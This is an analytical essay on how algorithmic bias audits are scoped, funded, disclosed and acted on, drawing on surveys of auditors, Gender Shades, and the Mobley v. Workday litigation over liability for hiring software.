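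A wide scope can also make an audit less effective. Birhane and colleagues found that audits had more impact when they named a specific target and made specific demands. They contrast these with ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which critics found too general to support any specific demand.

These two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to. An auditor could follow the warehouse company's applicants through every step and still report one precise finding, such as that women get interviews at 0.7 times the men's rate and that most of the gap appears when the company raises its threshold. The auditor would have to investigate widely to reach that finding, but the company could use it to decide what to change.

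### Methods

Industry practice relies heavily on measurement, and the available tools encourage this. Of the tools that Ojewale and colleagues found, 184 help set or manage standards and 116 measure performance. Another 43 help auditors discover harms, 13 support campaigns for change after an audit, and two help communicate the results. Only two of the tools for measuring performance were designed for qualitative analysis.

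These figures count what developers have built, not what auditors use. In the survey, 38% of respondents used none of the ready-made tools listed, and only 7% followed a standardised framework with its own set of tools. The rest had built or adapted their own. Custom methods may suit each job, but they make audits of similar products hard to compare.

Auditors have hardly any tools for some of their hardest work. A government auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that 90% of the job was working out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant and whether it made sense to join them. Before a fairness metric could be of any use at the warehouse company, an auditor would have to match the advertising platform's records with the vendor's scores and the employer's hires, and each organisation might identify the same applicant differently.

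Under the frameworks, auditors should also involve the people a system affects. About 41% of the auditors surveyed called this critical, but only two supplied documents showing they had done it. An internal audit lead at a social media company described workshops that produced many sticky notes and perhaps a couple of product changes, adding, "I've never seen any of that translate into model and into code". That is one person's experience, but it points to a gap, because it is much easier to tell auditors to consult people than to explain how engineers should use what those people say.

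Auditors and other respondents also disagreed about how much the code matters. Among all respondents, 74% rejected the idea that a bias audit should focus on unequal outcomes and ignore how the system was built, but only about a third of first-party and third-party auditors did. These groups had just 12 and 11 members, so the exact shares mean little. Still, the auditors' view seems reasonable, because an auditor needs the code mainly to find the cause of unequal outcomes.

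### Who chooses the criteria?

Companies choose most of the criteria because few outside standards are specific enough to use. The 184 tools for standards include 75 statements of principle and 41 checklists or other self-assessments, but only six methods for setting standards with the people affected. Even so, a civil-society auditor asked Ojewale and colleagues, "What are we auditing for?" Others wanted guidance on privacy or on whether a product works at all, since many templates focus on fairness.

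Survey respondents split almost evenly on whether the law should define an audit precisely (47%) or only provide standards and guidelines (53%). Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, worried that lawmakers would adopt too narrow a definition. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of the audit firm Parity, worried that a requirement to do "audits" would attract disingenuous businesses.

New York's law has since given both of them some support. It defines the calculation so narrowly that it leaves out age and disability, yet at least one auditor still satisfied it with random scores. A better rule would probably specify a few measurements that every auditor must report, and also require auditors to look for harms those measurements miss.

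### Who pays?

Most hired auditors get their fees from the companies they audit. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites precedents in other industries where auditors were compromised because the audited company selected, paid or employed them. Some of the strongest evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose a group of factories, assigned them auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

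The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. It is also easier for a second person to check a chimney than a judgement about fairness. Even so, the experiment is a good reason to doubt that professional ethics alone will keep hired AI auditors honest.

Existing safeguards, such as payment in advance or a ban on fees that depend on the result, deal with only part of the problem. An audit firm with a fixed fee may still be lenient to win next year's contract. It would gain much less from leniency if a regulator assigned auditors from a pool funded by the industry, as in Gujarat.

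The market shows little sign of moving that way. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital.

Companies can also influence an audit by controlling access. In a survey by Ojewale and colleagues, one civil-society auditor complained that companies usually let in only people "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Outsiders avoid this pressure but have other incentives, since a newsroom or an academic gets more attention for finding bias than for finding none. Publishing the data helps because other people can then find mistakes, as Barenstein did with ProPublica's figures. One journalist in the survey gave the code and data to the audited companies, reasoning that the companies had the strongest motive to find an error.

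### Who sees the report?

Auditors support more disclosure than they provide. In the survey, 82% of respondents thought the law should require at least some disclosure of results. But when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, only seven shared any documentation and four shared results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements, like the ones that kept some of Eticas's findings from the public. O'Neil said clients would not hire her if she insisted on publication.

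Individual auditors don't seem able to solve this problem, because an auditor who insists on publishing loses the client to one who doesn't. A legal duty to publish would apply to both. Publication doesn't seem to damage an auditor's reputation, since everyone whom several respondents named among the best in the field had published at least one audit.

Of the respondents, 42% favoured disclosing the full code, methods and results, while 39% favoured disclosing only the key figures. For the warehouse company, the key figures would be enough if they included the number of applicants, the missing data and the steps the auditor left out, but a ratio alone would not be enough.

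### Who must act?

Both the frameworks and the industry are weak on ensuring that someone responds to an audit's findings. Of the 43 auditors who answered, 28 lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 23 lacked the power they wanted to require changes before launch. Eighty percent of auditors had recommended at least one change that nobody made, though some of that advice may have been bad.

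None of the first-party auditors reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, compared with 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors. But better access doesn't settle where a company should put its audit team. One internal audit lead said the team had more authority in the risk and compliance department, but engineers dreaded hearing from it there.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) argues that accountability must include sanctions. Few of the frameworks include any, probably because researchers have no power to impose them. A framework could still state who will receive the findings, what they can do about them and by when. An impact ratio of 0.7 would be harder to ignore if the warehouse company's audit went to someone with the authority to suspend the software.

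### Which audits lead to change?

Birhane and colleagues found that journalists' audits had the most impact and that campaign groups often got results, while the effects of academic and consulting work were often unclear. After The Markup investigated an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients, officials abolished it. The law firm Foxglove helped overturn the algorithmic grading of British school-leavers. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction that stopped an algorithm from cutting support for people with developmental disabilities.

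These cases may exaggerate the difference. Birhane and colleagues chose prominent newsrooms and campaign groups, whereas their academic sample included hundreds of ordinary conference papers. Investigations that led nowhere are less likely to make an outlet prominent. The Idaho case also depended on a court order, not only on publicity. Still, it seems plausible that auditors who make specific demands and have allies with legal power achieve more than those who only publish measurements.

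The best-known test of the effect of publicity followed *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that named the companies it examined. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament to test software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies faces as male or female. The error rate for lighter-skinned men was below 1% for all three companies, but for darker-skinned women it ranged from about 21% to 35%.

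*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test a few months after the first audit was published. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, Megvii's from 34.5% to 4.1%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

This suggests naming the companies worked, but the comparison has weaknesses. The first test did not include Amazon and Kairos, so they may have improved too. The second test used the same photographs, and a company could have tuned its software to do well on similar ones. Five companies are also too few to support a general rule.

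Other cases suggest that public exposure doesn't reliably lead companies to fix biased systems. Twitter dropped its cropping algorithm after public complaints, but outsiders were still finding large gaps in Facebook's job advertising years after researchers reported the problem in 2019. Northpointe defended COMPAS after ProPublica's report. In New York, companies have published low impact ratios under their own names, but there is little evidence that doing so made their tools fairer.

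The face-classification companies had unusually strong reasons to respond. Nobody could defend the errors as useful, engineers could reduce them by retraining the software, and customers could compare competing products on the same test. By contrast, Facebook's delivery algorithm shows an advertisement to the people it predicts will respond, so making the audience more even may reduce clicks. Naming a company probably works best when the fault is easy to demonstrate, cheap to fix and of no benefit to the company.

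### Is the vendor or the deployer liable?

A lawsuit can put more pressure on a company than bad publicity, but a court must first decide whom people can sue. In the United States, the leading case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, once less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday argues that it only supplies software and that its customers make the decisions.

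In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), federal judge Rita Lin rejected part of that defence when ruling on whether the case could proceed. US discrimination law covers an employer's "agents", and she found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday the work of rejecting and advancing applicants. According to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024), she reasoned that without agent liability, it might be impossible to hold anyone liable when an agent intentionally discriminated without the employer's knowledge. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that the ruling relied heavily on how much decision-making the software allegedly did. By that logic, the maker of a spreadsheet program would presumably not be an agent, even if a recruiter used it to sort applicants.

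Lin's latest ruling on liability, on 22 June 2026, went further under California law. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she held that a vendor is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities such as screening, rejecting Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as medical leave.

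This doesn't free employers from liability. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that employment lawyers and the EEOC consider employers responsible for checking the tools they buy. Most people in the audit field seem to agree, since 86% of survey respondents thought vendors and clients should share responsibility for bias. Workday denies discriminating, and no court has found that it did.

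If both sides can be liable, both have a reason to audit. But the case also shows how the split between them can keep outsiders from finding out what happened. In May 2026, another judge ruled that Workday didn't have to hand over its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned its bias tests in a public fact sheet, but the judge held that this didn't waive the protection.

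The plaintiffs also wanted records of applicants. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, the judge ruled that Workday didn't control its customers' records, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. She encouraged the parties to work it out among themselves. But the plaintiffs won access to Workday's reports on its own workforce, because the company uses the same tools to hire.

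The missing records now help Workday's defence. More than 15,000 people have joined an age-discrimination claim against Workday, which the court provisionally allowed to proceed as a group claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the available data didn't include it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

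Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe being rejected or ignored in the same way by 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and by nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because people join such a case because employers rejected them, and their accounts would look much alike whether or not the software was biased. A proper audit would include successful applicants and compare how older and younger people fared at each employer before and after it switched the feature on. The auditor would need records from both Workday and its customers.

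### Can an audit make things worse?

Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that make a harmful practice look legitimate without changing it. Workday may well run careful tests, and it tells customers that it tests for bias, but applicants who sue can't see the results. HireVue advertised its audit widely. Birhane and colleagues note that the company moved to stop analysing applicants' faces only after a campaign group complained to a federal regulator, so the audit deserves little credit for that change.

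Even honest, public audits can fail to ask whether a system should be used at all. Ojewale and colleagues warn that an auditor who measures how accurately software predicts "criminality" may help its vendor improve it without asking whether anyone should be making such predictions. The *Gender Shades* follow-up found that the companies had become much better at classifying darker-skinned women, but that improvement does not address objections to the police using face analysis at all. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has argued that audits should not be the main policy response to harmful AI because they can leave the industry's power intact.

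These critics also want auditors to examine a system's purpose. At the warehouse company, an auditor would ask whether improving shifts would keep more supervisors than improving predictions. The right response might be to scrap the model instead of correcting its impact ratio. The liver-transplant and school-grading cases had similar outcomes.

Auditors have no special authority to decide whether a system should be used at all. A statistician can show that a welfare algorithm misses eligible families, but whether an agency should use such an algorithm is a political choice. Auditors can still record the system's purpose, the alternatives and the objections, so that a court, a legislature or the company's directors can't later say that nobody raised them.

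Defenders of today's audits argue, with some justification, that even poor ones produce evidence and train people. Gerchick and colleagues could show how much missing data might conceal in New York only because the law had made companies publish their flawed reports. After its commissioned audit, pymetrics also gave other researchers the records that revealed the disparities. A rule that allowed only comprehensive audits might have prevented both studies, though one unusually open vendor doesn't prove that audits lead to openness.

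Defenders of current practice also say that the research frameworks are too vague or too expensive to replace it. Someone at a large technology company told Ojewale and colleagues that many organisations "don't even know where to start", and a statement of principles won't help them much. Auditors in the survey ranked cost and companies' reluctance to be audited as their two biggest barriers. For a small employer, filling in a matrix of 260 judgements or interviewing dozens of rejected applicants could cost more than the software.

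This is a fair criticism of the frameworks as complete packages, but some of their most useful parts take little work, such as recording why the company chose its target. Publishing what an audit left out takes almost no effort and would also answer much of the complaint about audit washing, since a narrow audit misleads people mainly when they think it covered more. It wouldn't satisfy critics who think the company shouldn't be scoring applicants at all.
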